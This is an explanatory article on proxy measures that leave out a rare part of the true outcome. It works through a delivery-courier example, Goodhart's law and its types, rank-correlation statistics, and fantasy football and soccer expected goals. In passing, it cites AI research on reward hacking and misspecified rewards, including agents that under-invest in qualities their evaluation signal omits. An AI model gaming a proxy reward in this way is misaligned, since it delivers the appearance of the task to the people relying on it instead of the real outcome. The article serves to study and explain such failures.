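# Proxy targets that leave out a rare part of the true outcome

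## What it means for a target to leave out a rare part of the outcome

A proxy is a quantity that people predict, rank by or optimise in place of the outcome they care about. Many proxies cover most of that outcome but leave out a part that occurs rarely. Analysts rate football teams by the chances they create rather than the goals they score, dairy breeders for decades selected cows for milk and not for fertility, and investors rank funds on records that contain no crash. Leaving out the rare part can improve a forecast, because rare events are noisy, but it can also do great damage once someone is rewarded for the proxy. Economists discuss this damage as Goodhart's law, and machine-learning researchers discuss it as reward hacking. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), which compares cases from several fields, uses the general term "proxy failure".

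For example, a small delivery firm has five couriers. It earns 1 for each parcel they deliver, and each parcel they lose costs it 50.

| Courier | Delivered | Lost | Cost of losses | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 520 | 3 | −150 | 370 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 480 | 1 | −50 | 430 |
| D | 460 | 0 | 0 | 460 |
| E | 440 | 0 | 0 | 440 |

The couriers rank A, B, C, D, E by deliveries and B, D, E, C, A by net value, so the courier with the most deliveries has the lowest net value.

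Here the true outcome, Y, is net value, and the proxy, P, is the delivery count. The omitted component, S, is the cost of losses, the part of Y that P leaves out. In the simplest case, Y = P + S. The omitted component is also sparse, meaning that it is zero or absent in most observations. Three of the five couriers lost nothing, and the firm lost four parcels and delivered 2,400.

Those four losses took only 200 off a total of 2,400, or one twelfth, but they changed the ranking because the order depends on how much S differs between couriers compared with how much P differs. If every courier had lost one parcel, S would have been −50 for all of them and the ranking would have stayed the same. Neighbours in the delivery ranking are 20 apart and each lost parcel subtracts 50, so a single loss was enough to drop C behind both D and E. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey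 of AI training, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the ordering that the true objective gives. The delivery count fails to preserve that ordering for six of the ten pairs of couriers.

The sum Y = P + S does not fit every case. A heart drug can suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors can record within days, and also kill some patients by another mechanism. Heartbeats are not a part of survival, so adding a missing term to them would not give survival. The drug affects survival along two separate paths, and a proxy based only on heartbeats omits one of them.

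### Why people drop the rare part

Estimates based on few events are unreliable. If a careful courier loses one parcel a month on average, a careless one loses two, and the losses are independent, the careless courier will lose more parcels in only about six months out of ten. They will tie in about two, and the careful courier will lose more in the other two.

The high cost of each loss makes this worse. A count of independent events typically varies by about the square root of its average. If deliveries are independent, the monthly count for a courier who averages 480 will vary by about 22. For a courier who averages one loss a month, the number of losses will vary by about one, which costs 50. Adding S to the score therefore raises its random variation from about 22 to about 55.

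Rare parts of an outcome also tend to be discovered later and to cost more to record. The firm can count deliveries the same evening, but it learns of a loss only after a customer complains and somebody searches the depot. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth treats this difficulty of measurement as the main reason for using proxies. People count steps, for example, because health is hard to measure. On Neth's account, paying for the full measure makes sense only if it costs no more than the value people would lose by maximising the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, add that designers sometimes simplify a measure because they have too few observations to find the true relationship, and sometimes just because they prefer simplicity.

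There can be a good statistical reason to leave the rare part out. In the courier example, it depends on whether the couriers differ in how often they lose parcels. Courier A's three losses could be chance. If each of the four losses was equally likely to fall on any of the five couriers, one of them would have three or more in about one month in seven. If the couriers are equally careful, this month's losses carry no information about next month's. The proxy, delivery count, is then less noisy than this month's net value and predicts next month's net value better.

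Statisticians make the same trade on purpose when they use penalised regression, a family of methods that shrink a model's coefficients towards zero. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, explain that a well-chosen penalty introduces some bias but reduces the variance of the estimates enough to lower the average squared error of prediction. Dropping a term altogether is the extreme form of this shrinkage.

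The argument against leaving out the rare part is that averaging over time reduces noise but doesn't correct an omission. Over twelve months, the random variation in a courier's average score falls by a factor of about three and a half. But if A is careless, twelve months of delivery counts will reveal it no better than one month did. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, which fit the firm's choice well. The delivery count has little risk but a lot of distortion. Net value has no distortion, but if the firm based pay on it, one stolen parcel would greatly change a courier's pay for the month.

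### Predicting, selecting and rewarding

How much the omission matters depends on how people use the proxy. If the firm only wants to predict next month's income, it can take the delivery count and subtract the average loss of 40 per courier. Individual forecasts will sometimes be badly wrong, but the errors won't change how the couriers work.

Selection means choosing the items that score highest on the proxy from those that already exist. If the firm has to cut its staff to two and keeps the couriers with the most deliveries, it keeps A and B, whose net value is 870. The best pair, B and D, is worth 960. Selecting on the proxy did slightly worse here than choosing two couriers at random, which would give 880 on average. The damage is limited because nobody's work has changed and no pair can be worse than the worst one in the pool (A and C, at 800). That limit weakens when the chosen items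 produce the next generation, as bulls and cows do. Repeated selection can then move a whole population outside the range found among the original animals.

An agent that can change its behaviour may respond to a reward by reallocation, which means moving effort or resources from the omitted component to the proxy because only the proxy is rewarded. Suppose the firm starts to pay per parcel and each courier hurries, making 20 more deliveries and losing one more parcel. Total deliveries rise from 2,400 to 2,500, but net value falls from 2,200 to 2,050. Even B, D and E, who had never lost anything, now lose parcels, and no study of the old records would have shown this in advance. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts which base pay on something other than the employer's real objective will not in general give the best possible incentives,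 even when the employee does not mind risk. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a result from Wang and Huang that applies more directly to omissions, which is that an agent optimising a limited evaluation signal must under-invest in the qualities missing from it.

Reallocation is one of several ways a courier might respond to a target. A courier might instead improve, by planning a better route and delivering more without giving anything up. Another might scan parcels as delivered and leave them in the van. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) reviews work that separates improvement from gaming, defined as changing a feature that has no effect on the true outcome. Reallocation differs from both because the extra deliveries are real and the harm comes from what the courier gave up to make them.

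It is easy to turn a prediction into a reward scheme without noticing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when the decisions it supports influence the outcome it predicts. A private forecast of each courier's value becomes a reward scheme once the couriers learn that it decides their shifts. Hennessy and Goodhart analyze such a case. A statistician fits a model on honest past data and publishes it, and the people it will score then inflate their own figures at some cost to themselves. If that cost grows as the square of the inflation, each person inflates a figure in proportion to its weight in the model, so people manipulate the most informative figures the most. If everyone faces the same costs, all the predictions rise by the same amount. The statistician can then correct them by lowering the model's constant term, but everyone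 still bears the cost of the useless inflation.

A proxy's good record as a predictor is therefore weak evidence that the proxy is safe to reward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states formally that a positive correlation in past data does not establish that the policy which maximises the proxy also maximises the target. It adds that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce the true outcome.

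### Goodhart's law and its four types

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

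The British economist Charles Goodhart stated this in a general form in *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), a paper about Britain's troubles with a new monetary regime after 1971. The paper came from a 1975 conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published it the next year. In that version, Goodhart's law is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, in an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018). The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

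Neither version mentions an omitted component, and proxies can fail without one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which it happens:

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal, so a basketball team picked on height alone will play less well than its height suggests.
- Extremal: selection reaches values so unusual that the relationship people saw in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
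- Causal: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, acts on the proxy and spoils it, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The basketball and umbrella examples are from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who suggest in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that the regressional type tends to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial types. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional type seems remote from what the original law was about. The objection is fair, since Goodhart was describing attempts at control and a regressional gap can arise without any such attempt.

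An omitted component can produce all four types, but under different conditions. When people only select, it produces the regressional and extremal types. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss this as an ignored additional cause, where several things determine the goal and the metric relates to only some of them. If the omitted part behaves like the random error that people had already allowed for, it makes the regressional gap worse.

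That gap differs somewhat from the one in their basic model, where noise in the metric makes a high score overstate the goal. Here the metric is accurate but omits part of the goal. If losses are unrelated to how many parcels a courier delivers, an extra delivery still adds 1 to expected net value, and the manager misses only the information that a record of losses would have added. If the fastest couriers are also the ones who lose parcels, those at the top of the delivery ranking will have less net value than their delivery counts suggest.

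The extremal type appears when the omitted part does not behave like ordinary error. Losses might stay near zero up to some pace of work and rise steeply beyond it, and a firm whose couriers had never worked faster than that would have no record of the increase. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful.

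Rewards introduce the causal and adversarial types. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent with an incentive to raise the score does so by changing a cause that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric. The couriers' care with parcels was such a cause. It held steady until the new pay scheme gave them a reason to trade it for speed. They can make that trade without being hostile to the firm or even aware of the harm.

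Neth distinguishes a "subset proxy", which responds to some of the things that make up the true outcome but not others, from a "correlated proxy", which people use only because it tends to move with what they value. Deliveries are part of net value, while the miles on a courier's van are merely correlated with it. Both might forecast income about equally well, but a courier paid by the mile can drive in circles and produce nothing of value, whereas one paid by the parcel has to deliver parcels, each still worth 1. If the count is accurate and Y = P + S, the true outcome can fall while the proxy rises only if the omitted component falls by more than the proxy gains. The firm therefore knows to look for the damage in the omitted component, even if it cannot yet measure it. It loses that advantage if couriers begin to scan parcels they never delivered, because the recorded count is then no longer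 part of the outcome.

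## Measuring how much of the true ranking a proxy misses

Measuring what a proxy misses requires recording the true outcome for at least a sample of items and comparing it with the proxy. The delivery firm can do this for one month because it knows how many parcels each courier delivered and lost in that month. Several statistics describe the comparison, and each suits a different decision. When the omitted component is rare, the same proxy can score poorly on one statistic and almost perfectly on another.

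### Splitting the variance

The procedure begins with the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If Y = P + S, then

Var(Y) = Var(P) + Var(S) + 2Cov(P, S).

The covariance, Cov(P, S), is the average product of the two components' deviations from their means. It is negative when one component tends to fall as the other rises.

For the five couriers, Var(P) is 800, Var(S) is 3,400 and Cov(P, S) is −1,200. The covariance is negative because couriers with more deliveries also tended to have costlier losses. The variance of net value is therefore 800 + 3,400 − 2,400 = 1,800. The variance in the cost of lost parcels is more than four times the variance in delivery counts.

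The next step is the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome:

r = Cov(P, Y) / √(Var(P) × Var(Y)).

Since Y contains P, Cov(P, Y) equals Var(P) + Cov(P, S), which is −400 here. Dividing by √(800 × 1,800) = 1,200 gives r = −0.33. The squared correlation is 0.11, so P leaves 89% of the variance in Y unexplained.

It is tempting to skip this step and divide Var(S) by Var(Y). That works only if P and S are uncorrelated. For the couriers it would give 189%, which makes no sense as a share. The general formula is

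unexplained share = Var(S) × (1 − q²) / Var(Y),

where q is the correlation between P and S. The factor 1 − q² removes the part of S that moves in step with P, because a forecaster who knows P can already allow for it. Squaring also hides the sign of r. A forecaster can use a negative correlation as easily as a positive one, but a manager who simply picks the courier with the most deliveries cannot.

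### Matching the statistic to the decision

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation calculated on ranks. For n items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The couriers' ranks differ by 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2 places. The squares of these differences add up to 26, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Courier A, who drops from first to last, accounts for 16 of the 26.

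Kendall's rank correlation compares the number of pairs in the true order with the number reversed. The delivery ranking puts four pairs of couriers in their true order and reverses six, so its Kendall correlation is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Pair accuracy puts the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, and here it is 40%. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) uses pair accuracy as the main test of methods for ranking candidate proxies, because a team drawing up a shortlist acts on the order of the candidates, not the size of each estimate. A method with less bias in its estimates can still produce a worse order.

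Two more statistics cover only the top of the ranking. The first is the overlap between the top choices. The top two couriers by deliveries are A and B, and the top two by net value are B and D, so the lists share one name out of two. The second is regret, the true value lost by taking the proxy's top choice. The firm would pick A, worth 370, instead of B, worth 500, for a regret of 130.

| Statistic | Couriers | Result of choosing at random | Decision it serves |
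|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.11 | – | Forecasting a value for every item |
| Spearman's correlation | −0.3 | 0 | Ordering a whole list, as for a bonus scale |
| Pair accuracy (Kendall's correlation) | 40% (−0.2) | 50% (0) | Choosing between two items |
| Top-two overlap | 1 of 2 | 0.8 of 2 | Drawing up a shortlist |
| Regret | 130 | 60 | Taking a single item |

Regret is the only one of these measures in the units of the true outcome. Confusing D with E loses 20 and confusing A with B loses 130, but each counts as one reversed pair. Regret also depends on a single choice, so it varies more from sample to sample than a statistic that uses every pair.

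### Converting a correlation into pair accuracy

When P and Y are jointly normal, meaning roughly that they form an oval cloud with no unusual outliers, the correlation alone determines pair accuracy:

pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For two items chosen at random, the differences in P and in Y are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The proxy orders the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign. Sheppard's theorem gives the probability that both are positive as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). By symmetry, the probability that both are negative is the same, and adding the two gives the formula. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, note that Stieltjes had the theorem before Sheppard.

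*CL*, a teaching handout by Wuensch (2015), credits this use of the formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap and illustrates it with the heights of fathers and sons. Their correlation is 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% probability that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. The probability would be 86% with a correlation of 0.90, and 94% with 0.98.

The share of wrong pairs also equals the angle whose cosine is r, divided by 180 degrees. At r = 0.90 the angle is about 26 degrees, so 14% of pairs are in the wrong order. Near r = 1, the gap between r and 1 has to shrink about fourfold to halve the share of wrong pairs. Even at a correlation of 0.98, about one pair in sixteen is in the wrong order.

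### How a rare event breaks the formula

Suppose P is normally distributed with variance 1, and an event unrelated to P affects 2% of items and lowers the true outcome of each by 10.

The variance of S is 10² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96. The covariance is zero, so Var(Y) = 1 + 1.96 = 2.96. The unexplained share is 1.96/2.96, or 66%, and r is the square root of the remaining 34%, or 0.58. If the variables were jointly normal, that correlation would give a pair accuracy of 70%.

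Counting the pairs directly gives a much higher figure:

- In 96.04% of pairs the event strikes neither item, and the proxy orders them correctly.
- In 0.04% it strikes both. They lose the same amount, so the order is again correct.
- In 3.92% it strikes exactly one. That item almost certainly ends up lower, because a lead of 10 in P would be seven standard deviations. The proxy already had it lower half the time, which adds 1.96%.

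The total is 98%.

Both figures are right because they measure different things. The best forecast from P is P − 0.2, where 0.2 is the average loss. It misses by 0.2 for an unaffected item and by 9.8 for an affected one. After squaring, the 2% of items that are affected account for 98% of the unexplained variance. Pair accuracy counts each pair once, however large the error. The normal formula is inaccurate here because it assumes that the missing variance is spread over all the items, which would make every comparison slightly less reliable. The missing variance is actually concentrated in a few items, and comparisons among the rest are exact.

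Xu and colleagues derived the general version of this result. In their model, a small fraction of the data, the outliers, comes from a second distribution with enormously larger variance. However small that fraction is, the ordinary correlation tends towards the correlation among the outliers alone, but Kendall's correlation changes by only about twice the fraction. With 2% outliers, perfect agreement elsewhere and no agreement among the outliers, their formula gives a Kendall's correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to the 98% pair accuracy in the example.

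They count this robustness as an advantage of rank correlations because the outliers in their setting are interference. If the outliers are deaths or market crashes, the same robustness is a drawback. If the event took off 1,000 instead of 10, pair accuracy would stay at 98%, but the average regret for someone who picks the best of 100 items by proxy would rise from about 0.2 to about 20. They would lose nothing in 98 cases out of 100 and a very large amount in the other two.

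A sample of 50 items has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no event, in which case P and Y are identical in the sample and every statistic shows perfect agreement. If the sample contains one event, the unexplained share is around 66%, and with two events it is nearly 80%. A sample needs 149 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least one event.

### Disagreement at the top of the list

Even without rare events, a proxy can correlate highly with the true outcome over all items and still disagree with it about which items are best. *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (Meyer, 2009) collects the formulas for calculating the size of this disagreement. With r = 0.90, the top half by proxy and the true top half share 86% of their members. The overlap falls to 69% for the top tenth, 54% for the top hundredth and 44% for the top thousandth, and it tends to zero as the list becomes more selective.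 The correlation also falls to about 0.65 among the items in the top tenth by proxy, because their proxy scores lie close together while the omitted part varies as much as it does over all items.

The proxy can still be useful for selection. If the proxy and the true outcome are jointly normal, the items the proxy selects achieve a fraction r of the best possible gain over the average, at any cutoff. With r = 0.90, a manager who takes the top 1% by proxy picks about half of the true top 1% but gets 90% of the attainable gain, because most of the wrong picks are nearly as good as the right ones. For cases where it matters which items are selected, *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) extends Dunlap's idea to any pair of cutoffs. For example, the correlation between a US college entrance test and the military's aptitude test is 0.767. Among school-leavers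 who score above 22 on the college test, which is slightly better than average, 83% should be in the top half on the military test but only 43% in the top fifth.

Comparisons of AI systems show the same pattern. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examines a result in which automatic and human judges ranked 75 search systems with a Kendall's correlation of 0.89. Some of the systems were so weak that any judge could tell them apart from the others. Without the bottom 15, the correlation fell modestly to 0.84, which means that about 8% of the remaining pairs were in the wrong order. One system scored 0.81 with the automatic judge and 0.63 with the human judges. Errors among the stronger systems matter more because people rarely need help telling a good system from a terrible one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization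 Evaluation Metrics* (2022) recommends testing a metric on pairs of systems that it scores almost equally, since those are the comparisons researchers make in practice.

A rare event can cause more errors at the top of the ranking if it is related to the proxy than if it strikes at random, as in the earlier example. Suppose it strikes exactly the 2% of items with the highest P. Pair accuracy over all items falls only from 98% to 96%, but the top 2% by proxy now contains none of the true top 2%, and the item with the highest P is among the worst in the population. Anyone who plans to select from the top needs to calculate overlap and regret at the cutoff they intend to use.

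El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be when the gap between measure and goal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme gaps are much more common than under the normal curve. With a correlation of 0.90, it is safe to choose roughly the top half and no fewer. Choosing the top 14% requires a correlation of 0.99, and choosing the top 1% requires 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for normally distributed data. They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, using a measure that underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measure and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that the measure ranked first had a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

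### Correcting for noise in the true outcome

Everything so far treats the recorded outcome as the truth. If the record contains random error, even a perfect proxy will not match it exactly. The highest correlation a perfect predictor can reach is the noise ceiling, a term from brain imaging, where researchers test models against noisy scans. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, show that it equals the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the measured values, which is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5, and a perfect proxy will appear to leave 75% of the variance unexplained. Noise lowers pair accuracy in the same way, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out for metrics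 that researchers check against human ratings of machine-written text.

The standard remedy is the correction for attenuation, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, traces to Spearman in 1904:

corrected r = measured r / √(reliability of P × reliability of Y).

Suppose the measured correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.9 for the proxy and 0.4 for the outcome. Dividing 0.45 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is 0.6, gives a corrected correlation of 0.75. Removing the effect of measurement noise lowers the unexplained share of the variance from 80% to 44%.

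There are two common ways to estimate reliability. One is to split each item's observations into random halves, correlate the two sets of scores to get h, and calculate 2h/(1 + h). This formula corrects for each half having only half the data. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports the median corrected correlation over 500 random splits. The other way is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance and divide the result by the observed variance.

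Applied to the couriers, the second method gives an estimated reliability below zero. If all five were equally fast and careful, chance alone would give their net values a variance of about 2,480, with 480 from deliveries and 2,000 from losses. The observed variance is only 1,800, or 2,250 with the usual adjustment for a small sample. The Spearman correlation of −0.3 accurately describes who earned the most for the firm that month, but it isn't evidence of who is the better courier.

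In the example of the 2% event, the analyst also has to decide whether the rare part counts as noise before correcting for it. If the event is bad luck that is equally likely to strike any item each year, the items' long-run averages differ only in P, and the proxy ranks them perfectly. One year's outcome then has a reliability of 0.34 and a ceiling of 0.58, and the correction raises r from 0.58 to 1. If the event is a permanent defect in certain items, the reliability is 1, the correction leaves r at 0.58, and the proxy misses 66% of the variance. A single year of data looks the same in both cases, but a second year would distinguish them, because only about 2% of the affected items would suffer again under bad luck, while all of them would under a permanent defect.

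The correction also assumes that the errors in P and Y are independent, which fails when both come from the same records. For example, a run of busy days raises both a courier's deliveries and net value. Provenzano avoids this by estimating the proxy on one random half of the customers and the outcome on the other half. Corrected values can also exceed 1, as 16 of Provenzano's 69 did. Schumacker takes such values as a sign that the errors are not random and advises reporting them as 1.0, but sampling noise in the reliability estimates can also produce them. The correction only estimates how well the proxy would do against a cleaner record, and does not improve the proxy's predictions.

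### Putting a margin of error on the result

The bootstrap is the usual way to measure uncertainty. From a sample of n items, the analyst draws n at random with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. *Understanding Navon*, for example, did this 1,000 times for each correlation. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. The analyst has to resample items, not pairs, because the 1,225 pairs made from 50 items contain only 50 independent observations.

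Reliability estimates also need an interval. Provenzano estimated the reliability of the main outcome in an archive of online experiments at 0.104, with a bootstrap interval from −0.269 to 0.322. Correcting a correlation for noise in the outcome roughly triples it if the reliability is 0.104, but multiplies it by less than two if the reliability is 0.322. The correction is undefined if the reliability is zero or below.

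The bootstrap fails for events that the sample does not contain. If a sample of 50 items contains no events, no resample will contain one either, and the interval for r will run from 1 to 1. If the sample contains a single event, about 36% of the resamples will miss it, and the resampled values of r will fall into two clusters.

A better approach is to work out which event rates the data can rule out. If a sample of 50 items contains no events, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an event that lowers the true outcome by 10 would put the unexplained share at 85%, even though the proxy matches the true outcome perfectly in the sample. The size of that drop has to be estimated from outside the sample, since a sample without events contains no information about how bad they are.

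### Why past data cannot cover a change in behaviour

All these statistics describe how items behaved while the data were collected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make this point about algorithms that developers test on fixed past data. Once in use, an algorithm changes the people it serves, which changes the data it later receives.

New data may not help if the firm only recalculates the same statistics. When it began to pay per parcel, every delivery count rose by 20 and every net value fell by 30. The variances, the covariance and both rankings did not change. Spearman's correlation stayed at −0.3, pair accuracy at 40% and regret at 130, but the firm was 150 worse off. The statistics compare couriers with one another, so a change that affects all of them equally cancels out.

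To detect the damage, the firm has to compare levels of net value. It could pay a randomly chosen group of couriers per parcel, leave the others on their old terms, and record net value for both groups. The trial would have to run long enough for lost parcels to show up in each group and for the couriers to learn how to respond to the new pay.

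## Sports: yards without touchdowns, chances without goals

Fantasy American football is a convenient first case because a published formula defines its true outcome. In the real game, two teams try to carry or throw a ball to the far end of a 100-yard field, and a player who gets it there scores a touchdown. In the fantasy game, each participant picks a squad of real players from different teams and earns points each week based on how those players perform. *League Settings*, a help page of the National Football League (NFL), gives ten squads as the default league size. The squads face each other in pairs each week, and the higher score wins. Picking a squad is purely a matter of prediction, because participants cannot affect how the real players play.

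The NFL's default fantasy football rules, on a page called *Scoring*, give a player 1 point for every 10 yards gained by running or catching, 1 for each catch and 6 for each touchdown. A player loses 2 points for losing the ball in a fumble. Quarterbacks, who throw the ball, get 1 point for every 25 passing yards and 4 for each touchdown pass, and lose 2 for each pass the other team catches.

The table below applies these rules to ten running backs, whose main job is to carry the ball. Jones-Drew ranks these ten highest for the 2025 season in *NFL running back rankings, 1-64*. The totals leave out two-point conversions, a rare extra play that would not change the order.

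| Running back | Yardage points | Catches | Touchdowns | Fumbles lost | Full points (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson | 229.8 | 79 | 11 | 3 | 368.8 (2) |
| McCaffrey | 212.6 | 102 | 17 | 0 | 416.6 (1) |
| Taylor | 196.3 | 46 | 20 | 1 | 360.3 (4) |
| Cook | 191.2 | 33 | 14 | 3 | 302.2 (6) |
| Gibbs | 183.9 | 77 | 18 | 1 | 366.9 (3) |
| Achane | 183.8 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 322.8 (5) |
| Henry | 174.5 | 15 | 16 | 3 | 279.5 (7) |
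| K. Williams | 153.3 | 36 | 13 | 2 | 263.3 (8) |
| Barkley | 141.3 | 37 | 9 | 1 | 230.3 (10) |
| J. Williams | 133.8 | 35 | 13 | 2 | 242.8 (9) |

The ten backs scored 143 touchdowns on 3,336 runs and catches, or about one in 23, and those touchdowns supplied 27% of their points. Ranking the backs by yardage points alone still puts 40 of the 45 pairs in their true order, a pair accuracy of 89%, and Spearman's correlation is 0.92. The largest of the five errors puts Cook above Gibbs, who scored 65 more points. At the top of the list, taking Robinson over McCaffrey would have lost 48 points.

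Leaving out catches seems to cause more of these errors than leaving out touchdowns. If touchdown points are added to yardage points, five pairs are still in the wrong order, because Taylor moves up to first and Henry passes Achane. All five errors now rank a back who catches few passes above one who catches many. Adding catches and fumbles but not touchdowns leaves only three wrong pairs. Catches are more common than touchdowns, and the points from them vary more among these ten backs, with a standard deviation of 26 compared with 19 for touchdown points. When a proxy omits two things, adding back the rarer and more valuable one does not necessarily improve the ranking.

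### How well yards and touchdowns persist

A participant choosing a squad for next season needs to know which of last season's numbers will repeat. 4for4's *The Most Predictable Wide Receiver Stats* (2023) correlates consecutive seasons for wide receivers, whose main job is to catch passes. It includes every receiver since 2012 who had at least 40 passes thrown to him in each of the two seasons. The correlation is 0.65 for yards per game and 0.38 for touchdowns per game. If players' abilities stay the same and both seasons are equally noisy, the correlation equals the share of variation that reflects real differences between players, so about 62% of the variation in touchdowns per game would be noise. In practice, some of that 62% is real change, such as a new quarterback.

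The correlation for touchdowns per pass thrown to the receiver is only 0.12. Persistence in touchdowns therefore seems to come mostly from how often a team throws to a player, which also affects the player's yards. 4for4 cites DK Metcalf as an example of the noise. He scored on 9 of 19 passes near the goal line in 2021 and on 5 of 27 in 2022. His rate over five seasons was 32%. If he had a 32% chance of scoring on every pass, both seasons would be about one and a half standard deviations from expectation, which is not unusual.

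An older student project found the same order at three positions. Cherry, Witmondt and Woodlief (2017), in *Year to Year Statistical Correlation in the NFL*, used seasons from 2005 to 2015:

| Position | Yards | Touchdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Wide receivers | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Running backs | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Quarterbacks | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The study used season totals, so an injury lowers both figures, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The small gap for quarterbacks fits the rarity explanation, because a regular quarterback throws far more touchdowns in a season than a receiver catches. But rare events are not always the least repeatable statistic. For running backs, yards per carry had a correlation of 0.30, slightly below that for touchdowns, even though it averages over hundreds of runs.

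Touchdowns are still worth using in a forecast. Suppose the average receiver scores 5 in a season and one receiver scores 12. With a correlation of 0.38 and the same spread in both seasons, the best forecast for his next season from touchdowns alone is 5 + 0.38 × 7, or about 7.7. A forecaster should expect a receiver to keep about two fifths of his lead over the average in touchdowns and two thirds of any lead in yards. Chung (2025), in *Forecasting NFL Wide Receiver Touchdowns with a Temporal Linear Regression Model*, adds other predictors, using data going back to 1990, and attributes the volatility of touchdowns to quarterback play, chances near the goal line and the game situation.

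None of this directly tests whether yards predict next season's fantasy points better than this season's fantasy points do. The closest evidence is mixed. In 4for4's data, fantasy points per game (with half a point per catch) have a season-to-season correlation of 0.60, slightly lower than that of yards. Sharp Football Analysis (2024) found that fantasy points per game were the most stable statistic for receivers, even though touchdowns were among the least stable.

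### How expected goals works

Scoring is rarer in soccer, where teams often score once or not at all in a match. The best-known way to deal with this is a proxy called expected goals, or xG. Analysts fit a model to a large set of past shots and their outcomes. The model estimates the probability of a goal from where the shot was taken, its angle to the goal, and whether the player used a foot or the head. Newer models also use the positions of the goalkeeper and defenders.

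If shots like a given one go in 20% of the time, that shot adds 0.20 to the team's xG whether it ends up in the net or in the stands. The team's total is the sum over its shots:

xG = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Here goals are the true outcome Y, xG is the proxy P, and the omitted component S is goals minus xG, which captures the finish. A shot with probability p of scoring adds 1 − p to S if it goes in and −p if it misses. If the model is accurate and the player is average, these contributions have a mean of zero.

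An xG total doesn't show whether it came from many poor shots or a few good ones. Romano, in *A Critical Analysis of the Expected Goals (xG) Metric in Professional Soccer*, compares ten shots worth 0.099 each with one shot worth 0.99. Both add up to 0.99, but if the shots are independent, the team with ten poor shots has about a 35% chance of scoring nothing, compared with 1% for the team with one good shot.

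### Does xG predict later results?

Sander IJtsma made the claim that popularized xG among analysts in a January 2015 blog post, "The best predictor for future performance is Expected Goals". He used two seasons (2012/13 and 2013/14) from the five biggest European leagues and one season from the Dutch league. After each round of matches, he calculated several measures of each team's season so far and correlated them with its results over the rest of the season. Most of the measures were ratios, such as a team's xG divided by the combined xG of the team and its opponents.

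The xG ratio had the highest peak correlation with future points per game. McKinley reports in *The Replication Project* that after five games it predicted future results as well as the goal ratio ever did. The curve levels off after four or five games, though people often cite the post as evidence that xG becomes useful at that point. In *Expected goals, gamestate, and predictiveness*, ElHabr (2024) reads the original chart as showing an R² (squared correlation) above 0.5 only from somewhere between the 10th and 15th match.

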